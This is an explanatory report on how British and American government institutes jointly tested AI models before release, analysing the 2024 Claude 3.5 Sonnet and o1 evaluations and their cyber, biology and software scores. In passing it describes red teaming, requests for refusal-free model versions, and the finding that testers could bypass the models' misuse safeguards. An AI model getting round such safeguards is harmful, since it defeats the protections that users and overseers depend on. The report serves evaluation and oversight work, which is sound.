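# Joint testing of AI models by national institutes as a basis for shared findings on capability

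## The national institutes and what a shared finding would be

In joint testing of AI models, government institutes from two or more countries examine the same model and coordinate what they do, whether or not they run the same tests. Joint testing began in 2024, and the main institutes involved are British and American. The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (UK AISI under either name). The American government set up its own AI Safety Institute (US AISI) within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Both institutes belong to an international network of ten such bodies.

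Governments test models to find out, and sometimes announce, what they can do. A capability determination is an official statement that a named model can or cannot do a specified thing, made so that others can rely on it, though they may not. For example, if one government announces that a new model can break into a company's computers without human help, the developer may reply that the testers used artificial conditions. A rival government may suspect a trade motive, and even an ally may hesitate to restrict a product based on another government's finding.

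Outsiders cannot easily check a national institute's findings. The AI Safety Institute (2024) says it keeps the details of its methods confidential because people who knew them could manipulate the results. Often the model is not yet public either. Confidentiality and early access make a government's test worth having, but they also stop outsiders from repeating it. Joint testing is one proposed remedy. If scientists working for a second government test the same model and reach the same conclusion, a sceptic has to doubt two institutes rather than one.

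The most consequential question is whether a model can automate AI research. UK AISI's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), already mentioned tests of whether people could use AI systems to create more powerful ones, which might bring rapid advances. But most of the evidence from joint testing so far concerns cyberattacks and biology, so conclusions about AI research have to rely on analogies with those fields.

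### How an institute tests a model

Testers need no permission to test an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and they can use most other released models as ordinary customers. A pre-deployment test, which takes place before the model's public release, needs the developer's cooperation. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute asked for more access than customers get, including a "helpful only" version of the model, without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, testers still need to find out whether it can. The institute also asked to be able to switch off other safeguards and fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks), to talk with the developer's own testers, and to have guarantees that the company would not log the sessions.

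Then the testers need tasks. Sets of questions on a subject such as microbiology are the quickest to run. Other tasks need an agent, which is a model run in a loop with software tools so that it can take many steps towards a goal. UK AISI makes heavy use of "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent must find a token hidden in a target computer system. Red teaming is slower, because experts spend time probing what harmful help the model will give and trying to get round its safeguards. Uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search, are the slowest. They come closest to measuring what governments care about, but they take too much work to run in every field.

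UK AISI planned to test models in tiers. Automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Only worrying or surprising results would lead to expert red teaming and uplift studies, which can take several weeks. Its staff warned against making strong claims based on the automated tests alone, but when a release date is close, there may be time for little else.

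A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out its best performance through prompts, tools and computing budget. They may let the model write and run code, have it produce many answers and keep the best one, or set several copies to criticise each other's work. According to the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power used for training. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Two competent institutes can also report different scores for the same model on the same tasks because one of them worked harder on the prompts or allowed more attempts. Testers can overstate a model's capability if they tune their prompts on the tasks they later score, so UK AISI keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and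 scoring.

Scoring is easy for a captured flag or a multiple-choice answer. For open questions, UK AISI has a second model mark the answers against an expert-written list of required points, and it calibrates those marks against human ones. Because a score means little by itself, testers compare it with a baseline, usually the performance of people or other models on the same tasks.

The last step is the report. UK AISI drafts the methods and the general form of its conclusions before it receives the model, which saves time and makes it harder to fit the conclusions to the results. It planned to publish only a selection of its findings. To turn a score into a determination, someone must already have set a capability threshold, meaning a specific ability that points to potentially severe risk and should trigger some action. In its early work, UK AISI aimed to attach a set of tests to each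 threshold and define in advance which results would count as crossing it. Without an agreed rule of that kind, two governments can look at identical scores and still disagree about whether the model has the ability.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out in a review of AI governance that evaluations can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. A finding that a model cannot design a pathogen means only that the testers did not get it to do so with the tools and time they had. UK AISI's staff thought the science was too young for independent tests to certify that a model is safe.

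### The founding agreements

Governments have planned to share test results for as long as the institutes have existed. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, ten countries and the European Union agreed with ten companies to collaborate on testing the next generation of models, before and after release. China signed the summit's general declaration but was not part of this smaller group. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's account of the session's outcome, divided the work by country. Each government would see to external tests of the models developed in its own country, working with other governments where appropriate. It would also plan to share the results with countries where the model would be deployed, if it could do so safely. Eight of the ten companies had their headquarters in the United States. Read literally, the plan meant that the American government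 would oversee most of the testing and other governments would depend on the results it shared.

Britain built an institute that tested American models itself. On 1 April 2024 the British and American governments agreed a memorandum of understanding between their institutes. Under its terms, summarised in the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They would also share information within the limits of national law and contracts, so a developer's contract with one institute may keep that institute's results from the other.

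The Bletchley group met again in Seoul on 21 May 2024. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the same ten countries and the EU undertook to make their technical methods more compatible, perhaps by exchanging tests or writing them together, and declared a shared ambition to form an international network. In the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024), the chair of UK AISI argued that such a network would make it simpler for companies to deal with several countries on testing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for international institutions, adds that companies do not want to arrange access in many different ways, supply the same information repeatedly, or wait through repeated tests that yield the same evidence. This argument is based on convenience,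 so it would hold even if nobody found a joint result more believable than a national one.

Britain also announced a bilateral partnership with the Canadian institute at the time of the Seoul meeting. The two countries renewed it in October 2026 and agreed to explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

US AISI had no access to unreleased models until 29 August 2024, when it obtained access through agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements cover each company's major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* adds that US AISI planned to give the companies feedback in close collaboration with its British counterpart. From then on, the two institutes could test the same model before its release.

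The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its ten members are the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Kenya, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore and Australia. Kenya is a member although it had not signed in Seoul, while Germany and Italy had signed but have no seats of their own. The launch document, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, lists four areas of work: safety research, good practice in testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development. A common approach to interpreting results bears most directly on shared findings. The network changed its name in December 2025, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in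 AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members as of July 2026.

### Voluntary access, advisory findings

Developers in Britain and the United States take part in testing by choice. The American agreements of 2024 are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The White House framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, completed two years later, is also voluntary, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. A company can withdraw its cooperation at any time, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* stresses that the institute would then have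 no recourse. An institute that publishes an unwelcome finding therefore risks losing access to the company's next model. Released open-weight models carry no such risk, so they are easier for a large group of countries to test together.

The institutes also do not license anything. UK AISI is not a regulator, does not label systems "safe" and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. It does not guarantee that its feedback is accurate, and it describes itself as a secondary check. Its position had not changed by October 2026, when the AI Security Institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it did not wish to impose requirements on developers. US AISI likewise undertook to suggest safety improvements but had no power to insist on them. A finding from either institute has only as much force as other people give it,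 so it matters who accepts it.

### Three degrees of pooling

Governments use the word "joint" for different arrangements. In the loosest, institutes run separate tests and publish the results in one document. Each institute picks its own tasks and does its own elicitation, and neither vouches for the other's results. US AISI and UK AISI worked this way in 2024 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls the tests "separate but complementary". Agreement between separate tests is some evidence for a finding, because two sets of tasks are unlikely to share the same flaw. When the tests disagree, a reader can rarely tell whether the tasks, the elicitation or the scoring caused the difference.

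Institutes pool more when several of them run one protocol, with the same tasks and scoring rules. The American, British and Singaporean institutes did this in the network's first exercise, a pilot on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. One lesson, NIST reported, was that small differences in method can affect the results. A common protocol helps expose such differences, and if the scores still match, other laboratories have reason to think they could reproduce them. But a badly chosen task spoils every institute's results. Institutes can also take part in different ways. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines the network's three exercises and records each institute's say in the design separately from whether and how it ran the models. An institute that ran a protocol written elsewhere can vouch for the scores with more confidence than for the choice of tasks.

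In the fullest form of pooling, the institutes agree on a single text that states what the model can do, and all of them put their names to it, as happened in 2026 with the Chinese model Kimi K3. Readers get one answer, but the institutes must first agree on what counts as crossing a threshold and how confident they are. The final text may not show how much they disagreed at first or which of them did the testing.

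Adoption goes further than all of these, because a government that did no testing accepts the finding as its own and acts on it, for instance when deciding what its ministries may buy. The Bletchley governments planned to share outcomes with countries where a model would be deployed, though receiving an outcome is much less than adopting it. Yet most countries have no institute that could test an advanced model, so adoption is the only way they can have a determination at all.

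A shared determination is a capability determination that several governments issue or adopt as their own. Publishing two sets of results in one document does not produce a shared determination, and neither does a common protocol that ends in a table of scores without a conclusion. Governments can share a determination without testing jointly, for example if nine of them adopt the finding of a tenth. The case for joint testing therefore has to be that it makes governments more likely to adopt the same finding.

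## Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024: the first joint test by two governments

In the autumn of 2024 the American and British institutes, US AISI and UK AISI, tested an unreleased model together for the first time. The model was an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. The institutes published a technical report, *Joint Pre-Deployment Test*, on 19 November. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are now of historical interest. The report is still useful as a detailed record of how the two governments divided the work and how much they were willing to conclude from it.

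UK AISI tested the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its own before that version was released in June, and shared the results with US AISI, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024). In October, US AISI had its own scores to compare with UK AISI's.

### From first access to publication

The institutes had access to the model for a limited period before its release. They do not give the dates, but US AISI's agreement with Anthropic dates from 29 August, so its testers had less than eight weeks.

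Both teams began with trial runs on a development set of tasks reserved for tuning. Staff checked the results by hand for faults that might have held the model back. In the biology trials, for example, the agent often made formatting errors when it passed text to its tools. Staff adjusted the prompts and test environments to fix such problems, then ran the full set of tests, reviewed the results and wrote them up.

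Staff found a few more bugs during that last review and corrected them in the scored tasks. UK AISI repaired a Python tool that had been timing out. It also added the name of a target machine to the prompt, because the agent had not used the name properly where it was stored before. Scores rose after these two repairs. UK AISI also gave credit where the agent had found the right answer but submitted it in the wrong format. These changes were reasonable, since the aim was to measure the model and not the test equipment. But a reader in another government has to trust that the staff looked as hard for errors that raised the score as for errors that lowered it.

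The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release. Everyone else had to wait until four weeks after it.

For many of the tests, the institutes ran the model as an agent. In each round, the testers' software sent the model the task, a description of the tools and a record of everything the agent had done so far. The model wrote out some reasoning and proposed an action. The software turned the proposal into a command, ran it in an isolated virtual environment and added the output to the record. The loop continued until the agent reached its goal or used up its allowance. Depending on the task, the agent could run Linux commands, run Python programs, edit files or, in the cyber tests, take compiled programs apart to see how they worked.

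Running the agent cost much less than paying a person to do the same tasks. The institutes therefore warned that their results might understate what someone could get from the model by spending more on extra attempts or a better agent.

To see whether the upgrade made a difference, the testers also ran tasks on three models that were already public: the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. If a new model does no better than one that has been public for months, its release probably adds little risk. The comparison favoured Claude, because the testers had tuned their agents mainly on its two versions. The tuning made them less likely to miss a dangerous improvement, but it may also explain a small lead over an OpenAI model.

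The report gives many results as Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. This measure suits hacking, where an attacker can see whether an attempt worked and try again if it did not. The testers also calculated standard errors, which show how much an average might change with a different sample of tasks. They divided the standard deviation of a model's scores on individual tasks by the square root of the number of tasks, so the error is larger when there are fewer tasks. Standard errors do not account for weak prompts or faulty tools, which can also distort a score.

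### Who tested what

According to the report, the two institutes each ran independent tests and consulted each other on methods and on how to interpret the findings. The tests covered four domains.

| Domain | US AISI's tasks | UK AISI's tasks | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Five of the eight LAB-Bench question sets | Not disclosed | US AISI's only |
| Cyber | Cybench: 40 public challenges | 47 challenges: 15 public, 32 private | Both |
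| Software and AI development | Nine tasks from the public benchmark MLAgentBench | 14 families of tasks, some of them public | Both |
| Safeguards | Own tests | Own tests | Both |

There was no domain in which both institutes published results from the same set of tasks run under the same rules. A trade press report, MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), put "joint" in quotation marks in its headline and called the testing parallel in the summary below it.

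The institutes used the same basic agent design, and US AISI adapted Cybench to run on Inspect, the open-source testing software that the AI Security Institute had built. Sharing tools saves work and makes results easier to compare, but a weakness in the shared agent design could have lowered the model's scores in both institutes' tests. Agreement between the institutes is therefore slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two teams that had built everything separately.

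In software and AI development, the domain closest to automating AI research, the upgraded model scored somewhat higher than the reference models in both institutes' tests. Both institutes also tested the model's safeguards against misuse and found that users could bypass them.

### Biology

US AISI used LAB-Bench, a benchmark whose public version had 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Models had already come close to expert scores on many tests of textbook knowledge, so the institute would have learned little from another. It ran the LAB-Bench sets on DNA and protein sequences (600 questions), molecular cloning (33), faults in laboratory protocols (108), and the figures (181) and tables (244) in research papers. US AISI thought the questions on sequences, cloning and protocols were the most relevant to misuse, because work with dangerous organisms uses the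 same skills.

US AISI took its human baseline from answers that experts with PhD-level training had given for LAB-Bench. The experts could skip questions, but the models had to answer all of them. To make the comparison fairer, US AISI gave the experts the score expected from random guessing on each question they had skipped. The experts could also use software on the sequence and cloning questions, so US AISI gave the models a Python interpreter with biology packages for those two sets.

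With these tools, the upgraded Claude did slightly better than the experts on sequences, matched them on tables, and scored well below them on cloning, protocols and figures. Without tools, it scored below them on everything except tables. Whether it outperformed the experts on sequences therefore depended on whether the testers let it run code. The tools made no clear difference on cloning.

Some of the scores in the report's bar charts are much more precise than others. For a model that gets half its answers right, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points on the 600 sequence questions and about 9 on the 33 cloning questions.

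US AISI argued that multiple-choice questions can show that a model lags far behind experts but are less informative once it has caught up, partly because a model can reach the right option by eliminating the wrong ones. Testers then need other methods, such as uplift studies in a real laboratory. The test also covered only ordinary research tasks and left out knowledge of biological weapons. The model scored low, but no score on this test could have shown whether it could help someone build a weapon.

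Later work on the benchmark supports this caution. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) explain that the original used multiple choice to make marking easier and gave models the relevant figure instead of making them find it in a paper. When they removed such features, models' accuracy fell by 26 to 46 percentage points on comparable families of tasks. They also report that newer models have exceeded the human baseline on the original cloning questions, but repeat an earlier warning about how far to trust the human scores for that set.

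### Cyberattacks

Both institutes published cyber results, so this is the best place to see what a second government's test adds.

US AISI used Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four competitions for professionals. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) grades each challenge by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. US AISI gave each model ten attempts at every challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt.

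The upgraded Claude solved 13 of the 40 challenges at least once, a Pass@10 of 32.5%, while the best reference model solved 14, or 35%. By the report's own method, the standard error on each figure is between 7 and 8 percentage points, so the gap of one challenge is too small to show which model was better. The difficulty of the challenge mattered far more. No model solved a challenge that had taken the first human team longer than 75 minutes. A longer run would probably not have changed much, because halving the allowance to 50 messages lowered the upgraded model's success rate by less than 1%.

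The testers' set-up affected the results. When Zhang and colleagues ran the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet without step-by-step guidance, it solved no challenge that had taken people more than 11 minutes. In US AISI's test, the earlier version solved a 20-minute challenge in seven of ten attempts and a 75-minute one in one of ten. US AISI used a different agent and repaired bugs in some of the challenges.

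UK AISI took 15 challenges from a public competition and added 32 private ones written by its own and outside experts. Private challenges can follow plausible cases of misuse more closely and are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. Expert reviewers rated each challenge by the skill a person would need to solve it. The "technical non-expert" level describes someone such as a software engineer with little or no knowledge of security, and the "cybersecurity apprentice" level describes someone with one to three years of professional experience. Only a few challenges were above apprentice level, and none required the skills of hackers working for a state.

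| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June version | o1-preview | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, 29 non-expert tasks, Pass@10 | 90% | 82% | No result | 52% |
| UK AISI, 14 apprentice tasks, Pass@10 | 36% | 29% | No result | 0% |
| US AISI, Cybench, average over all attempts (± standard error) | 26.5% ± 6.6 | 25.3% ± 6.4 | 25.8% ± 6.5 | 19.0% ± 5.4 |

The upgraded model solved five of the 14 apprentice tasks, and its predecessor solved four. With so few tasks, the standard error is about 13 percentage points. Yet NIST included this comparison in its public summary, beside the Pass@10 figures from Cybench. A hasty reader would conclude that the new model was ahead in the British test and behind in the American one, though each gap was a single task. NIST did warn that small differences might lie within the margin of error.

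The upgraded model improved most clearly at exploiting vulnerabilities at the non-expert level, where it solved 82% of 17 tasks, compared with 59% for the June version. UK AISI saw little or no change in most other skills. In planning and carrying out longer attacks, the upgraded model failed all eight tasks at apprentice level or above, though UK AISI thought its automated tests covered this area too thinly to support strong conclusions.

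UK AISI also had a person work alongside the model on three tasks that it had failed alone, to find out how much help it needed. The tester could add hints to the prompt or correct the agent when it got stuck. On the hardest task, the model found two of the three weaknesses in the target but could not complete the central step. On another, it could not write a working program even after the tester had supplied the right approach and some of the code. On the third, it made a correct plan but could not carry it out. This kind of evidence is slow to collect, but it helps explain the low scores by showing that the model often understood part of the problem and then failed to finish the task.

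The model did slightly worse on the private tasks than on the public ones. This may be because some of the public tasks were in its training data, but the two sets of tasks were too small and too different for UK AISI to be sure.

The institutes used different tasks but agreed on the main points. The upgrade made at most a modest difference to the model's hacking ability, and the model could solve simple challenges but not hard ones. No other capability finding in the report has such good support from both institutes, but they listed their cyber results separately and wrote no joint statement of what the model could do.

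Newer models have far surpassed these results. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that this later Anthropic model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that it averaged about 85% across attempts on apprentice tasks, a stricter measure than the Pass@10 by which the 2024 model reached 36%. Cybench no longer separates the leading models. Mythos Preview solved every challenge in a 35-task subset at the first attempt, according to *Section 3* of an online summary of Anthropic's own tests. Epoch AI's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024)* ranks the 2024 model 157th of 248, down from third of 80 at its release.

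Joint findings go out of date quickly because models are improving so fast. UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. A finding about one named model may stay correct, but if a government takes half a year to decide whether to adopt it, the finding will no longer describe the latest technology.

### What a third government could rely on

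In late 2024, a government without its own testing institute could have relied on the report's scores as measurements, perhaps to decide whether its ministries could buy the model. It could also have hired someone to check some of the scores, since LAB-Bench and Cybench are public and the model was publicly available after 22 October. It could not have repeated the British tests on the 32 private cyber challenges. A government that wants the extra assurance of private tasks has to take those results on trust.

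UK AISI also tested the model in biology, but said only that it was not publishing its findings "at this time". The policy it had set out that February allowed it to withhold proprietary, sensitive or security-related information, and biology results might easily qualify. Outsiders cannot tell which of these grounds applied. The institute may have found something worrying or nothing of interest, or it may have decided that the questions themselves were too dangerous to reveal.

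The third government therefore gains nothing in biology from having two institutes do the testing. It has one American result, from a multiple-choice test that did not cover weapons. The British work missing from the report may well have been more relevant, since UK AISI lists the use of national-security expertise among the advantages of testing by a state body. The institutes discussed how to interpret their findings, but UK AISI does not say in the report whether its biology results supported the American ones, so the reader cannot assume that they did.

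An institute can publish its conclusion about a model's dangerous biological knowledge without publishing the test questions, which there are good reasons to withhold, and often without the scores. UK AISI could have stated in one sentence whether its own tests gave it any reason to doubt the American conclusion. That would have revealed very little about its methods, although a sceptical government would still have had to trust the statement. Its staff had recognised a similar problem with companies, which need enough information to trust a test but not so much that they learn the whole method. A close ally might have received a private briefing, but a government cannot easily cite a confidential finding to its parliament or to a company whose product it wants to restrict.

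The report's disclaimer applies to the results in every domain. US AISI and UK AISI wrote that nobody should treat the results as an indication of whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They called the findings preliminary and partial. They had tested only a few domains, and they noted that the version they tested before release might differ from an updated one. They also warned against using the comparisons with other models to choose between products.

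The evidence supports the disclaimer, since a few weeks of testing with one basic agent design could not establish that a model was safe. But the disclaimer leaves most of the decision to the third government. That government knows that the model solved 36% of a set of apprentice-level hacking tasks, but not whether the American and British governments consider this acceptable or dangerous, because the report sets no threshold at which a score should lead to action. The third government would have to choose a threshold itself, which is hard to do without technical staff.

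Other readers drew stronger conclusions than the institutes had. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* that the biology and safeguard results raised alarming questions about the state of AI safety. The AI Agent Index, an academic catalogue of AI agents, lists the test in its *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)* entry under external red teaming or comparable auditing, which may suggest a more complete inspection than the institutes claimed to have made. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* (2024) mentions the joint test but bases its judgment of the model's risks on the company's own analysis.

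## OpenAI's o1, 2024: when two institutes' results point different ways

On 18 December 2024, a month after their report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI published a second report, on OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had released on 5 December. The model was an early "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The institutes had again tested the model before its release, using much the same procedure, and the report carried much the same disclaimer. The tests covered cyber, biology, and software and AI development, but not safeguards.

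The two sets of cyber results had agreed on the main points in the Claude test, but they seemed to conflict for o1. On the American tasks, o1 solved more challenges than any comparison model, but it did worse than Claude on the British tasks.

### The cyber results side by side

US AISI again ran Cybench, and UK AISI ran its own set of 47 challenges. The reference models were o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The upgraded Claude was the best reference model, or tied for best, on every measure in the table.

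| Test | o1 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| US AISI, Cybench, 40 tasks, Pass@10 (± standard error) | 45% ± 8.0 | 35% ± 7.6 |
| US AISI, Cybench, average over all attempts (± standard error) | 34.5% ± 7.1 | 29.8% ± 6.9 |
| UK AISI, non-expert tasks, Pass@10 | 79% | 90% |
| UK AISI, 13 apprentice tasks, Pass@10 | 36% or 46% | 46% |

The institutes did not say in December how many of the tasks were non-expert. A month earlier, US AISI and UK AISI had counted 29 non-expert and 14 apprentice tasks in a set of the same size. The December percentages fit 29 non-expert tasks, of which o1 would have solved 23 and Claude 26.

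The technical report gives two figures for o1 on the apprentice tasks. Its opening list of cyber findings has o1 and Claude both at 46%, but its detailed results have o1 at 36%. NIST's public summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, last updated in February 2025, also gives 36%. Six tasks out of 13 is 46%, but no whole number of tasks out of 13 comes to 36%, since four is 31% and five is 38%. Five out of 14 is 36%, so the lower figure may rest on the older count. Either way, the models were at most about one task apart, but the published figures don't establish whether they tied, and a third government would have to ask UK AISI.

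### How much a ten-point gap means

The gap on Cybench is ten percentage points, or four tasks. Suppose first that the two scores are independent, as they would be if each model had faced its own random selection of challenges. The standard error of the gap is then the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors:

√(8.0² + 7.6²) ≈ 11.0 percentage points

The gap is therefore about 0.9 standard errors. Two equally able models would have more than a one-in-three chance of differing by at least that much.

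But o1 and Claude attempted the same 40 challenges. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains why this matters with a comparison to school exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. The ten-point gap is stronger evidence of a difference in ability if both students took the same exam.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, turns this into a method. The analyst subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question, then calculates the standard error of those differences. Because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, this removes much of the chance variation that comes from which questions the test includes. Miller recommends this paired comparison wherever two models have answered the same questions.

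US AISI published its Cybench results task by task, so readers can compare the two models on each task. o1 solved all 14 tasks that Claude solved and four more, so the difference is 1 on four tasks and 0 on the other 36. The standard error of the average difference is 4.8 points, less than half the earlier figure. This makes the gap about 2.1 standard errors, above the 1.96 conventionally required for statistical significance.

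That would be a hasty conclusion with so few tasks. The calculation relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that error bars calculated this way are usually too narrow. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time contained it only 92.5% of the time.

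It is safer here to count only the tasks on which the models differed, because the 36 ties do not show which was better. The other four tasks all favoured o1. If the models were equally able, each of these tasks would be as likely to favour one as the other, and all four would favour the same model one time in eight. The Cybench result therefore suggests that o1 was better but does not establish it. One of the four tasks, noisy-crc, is weak evidence because o1 solved it in only one of ten attempts.

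The gap in the British results is no more certain. If o1 solved 23 of 29 non-expert tasks and Claude solved 26, the gap is about 1.1 times its standard error, which is about 9.5 points when the scores are treated as independent. UK AISI did not publish a full task-by-task table, so outsiders cannot compare the two models on each task. Even in the best case for Claude, where it solved every task o1 did and three more, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided, in either direction, one time in four.

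### Disagreement, different tasks or chance

The two institutes did not contradict each other about o1. Their results would conflict only if both tests measured the same hacking ability, and the details suggest that they did not. The three Cybench challenges that only o1 solved were all in cryptography, which accounts for 15 of the 40 challenges. UK AISI grouped its tasks under nine skills, such as finding vulnerabilities and operating on networks, and cryptography is not one of them. A model that was unusually good at mathematical puzzles would therefore gain more on the American test.

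The two gaps together are also more informative than either alone. One model succeeded and the other failed on some of the Cybench and British non-expert challenges. If the source of these challenges made no difference to which model solved them, the chance that o1 would be the one to solve all four from Cybench is between one in 35 and one in 20. The exact figure depends on how many British tasks each model solved alone, which only UK AISI knows. This is moderate evidence that the tests favoured different models, but it is somewhat weaker than it looks because people would make this calculation only after noticing the contrast.

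The institutes probably measured different things. Readers cannot tell from the published results whether the tasks or the testers' software caused the difference. Each institute adapted its own agents to an early version of o1 that had trouble using tools, and one adaptation may have worked better than the other.

Repeated tests of the same model also give an idea of how much scores can vary. Both institutes ran their tests on the same version of Anthropic's Claude in both exercises. Between the two reports, its Cybench result rose from 13 to 14 solved challenges, and its score on the British apprentice tasks rose from 36% to 46%. One more solved task and one fewer task in the set would explain the second rise. A ministry that chose between products based on a gap of one or two tasks would be responding to noise.

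In their public summary, the institutes described o1's performance as largely on par with the reference models across all three domains, except for its additional ability in cryptography challenges. NIST published that sentence and UK AISI cross-posted it, so it is closer to a shared determination than anything in the Claude report. But it compares o1 with other models and does not specify what o1 can do to a real computer system. The cryptography exception is based only on the American test.

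### An early version with faulty tool calls

The version of o1 that OpenAI supplied had several problems with calling tools and formatting its output. When the testers' software cannot read an agent's command, the agent uses up a turn without making progress.

Staff at both institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple mechanisms to help the agent recover from its errors. Some faults remained after the first full run, so the testers went back to the tasks they had reserved for tuning, reduced the number of faults, and reran the full set of tests. All the published scores come from o1 with these aids in place.

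The repairs may have been incomplete. In Bugged Tools, a British task family, a model has to answer questions using external tools that may be broken. o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, while o1-preview, the earlier and supposedly weaker model, succeeded in 73%. The institutes do not explain the drop, but trouble with tool calls is an obvious possible cause.

US AISI and UK AISI wrote that a version of o1 better optimised for tools might do better on many of the tests, and they made no claims about how other versions would perform. The version they tested also lacked some of the safety measures planned for the public release. The institutes' caution was justified, but it limits how a third government can use the findings, because a capability determination concerns a named model and "o1" was the name of more than one version. A government could treat the scores as the minimum the early version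 could do. To apply them to the product its ministries might buy, it would need at least a short retest of the released version.

The limit on the length of each attempt may also have lowered o1's scores. On Cybench, the other models gained little after a certain number of messages, while o1 kept solving more challenges as it approached the 100-message limit. The institutes therefore probably underestimated o1 more than the other models. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that raising such limits changes the measured capability of agents and how fast the most advanced models appear to improve.

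The biology results also varied with the testers' effort. US AISI again used the LAB-Bench questions, and UK AISI again withheld its findings. With software tools, o1 scored below the human experts on the 33 molecular cloning questions. It matched the experts when US AISI asked each question 20 times and took the most frequent answer. US AISI did not repeat this on the 600 sequence questions because of the cost.

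US AISI also changed some of the sequence questions from multiple choice to open questions, and scores generally fell. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 for a DNA fragment whose correct length was 379. With multiple choice, such an answer could still have led the model to the right option. Two institutes that made different choices about repetition and format could have reported quite different biology scores for o1 without either making a mistake.

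For the cyber test, US AISI had help from the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. Specialists from all three organizations read transcripts from o1 and the reference models, then gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the Cybench tasks were and what the models' strengths and weaknesses might mean for real operations. People with operational experience can often see whether an agent failed because it lacked a skill or made a trivial error, which a score does not show.

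The institutes did not publish these opinions, so allied governments know that American security specialists looked at the evidence, but not whether it worried them. The specialists' judgment might have been more useful to another government than the 45% figure.

### Software and AI development in both reports

For software and AI development, US AISI used MLAgentBench, a set of tasks in which an agent must improve a machine-learning model or make it run faster. In one task, the agent trains a program to recognise marine animals in underwater photographs. US AISI kept nine of the original 13 tasks and dropped those that would have required the agent to spend much of its time on preparation.

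The tasks use different measures, such as accuracy, prediction error or speed, so US AISI put them on one scale:

normalised score = (agent's result − baseline) ÷ (best human result − baseline)

The baseline is usually the result of the code the agent starts with. The best human result comes from public competition rankings or, where there are none, is set to the highest possible value. Suppose the starting code classifies 50% of images correctly and the best human entry 90%. An agent that reaches 70%, halfway between the two, scores 50%. US AISI counted anything below the baseline as 0% and anything above the best human result as 100%.

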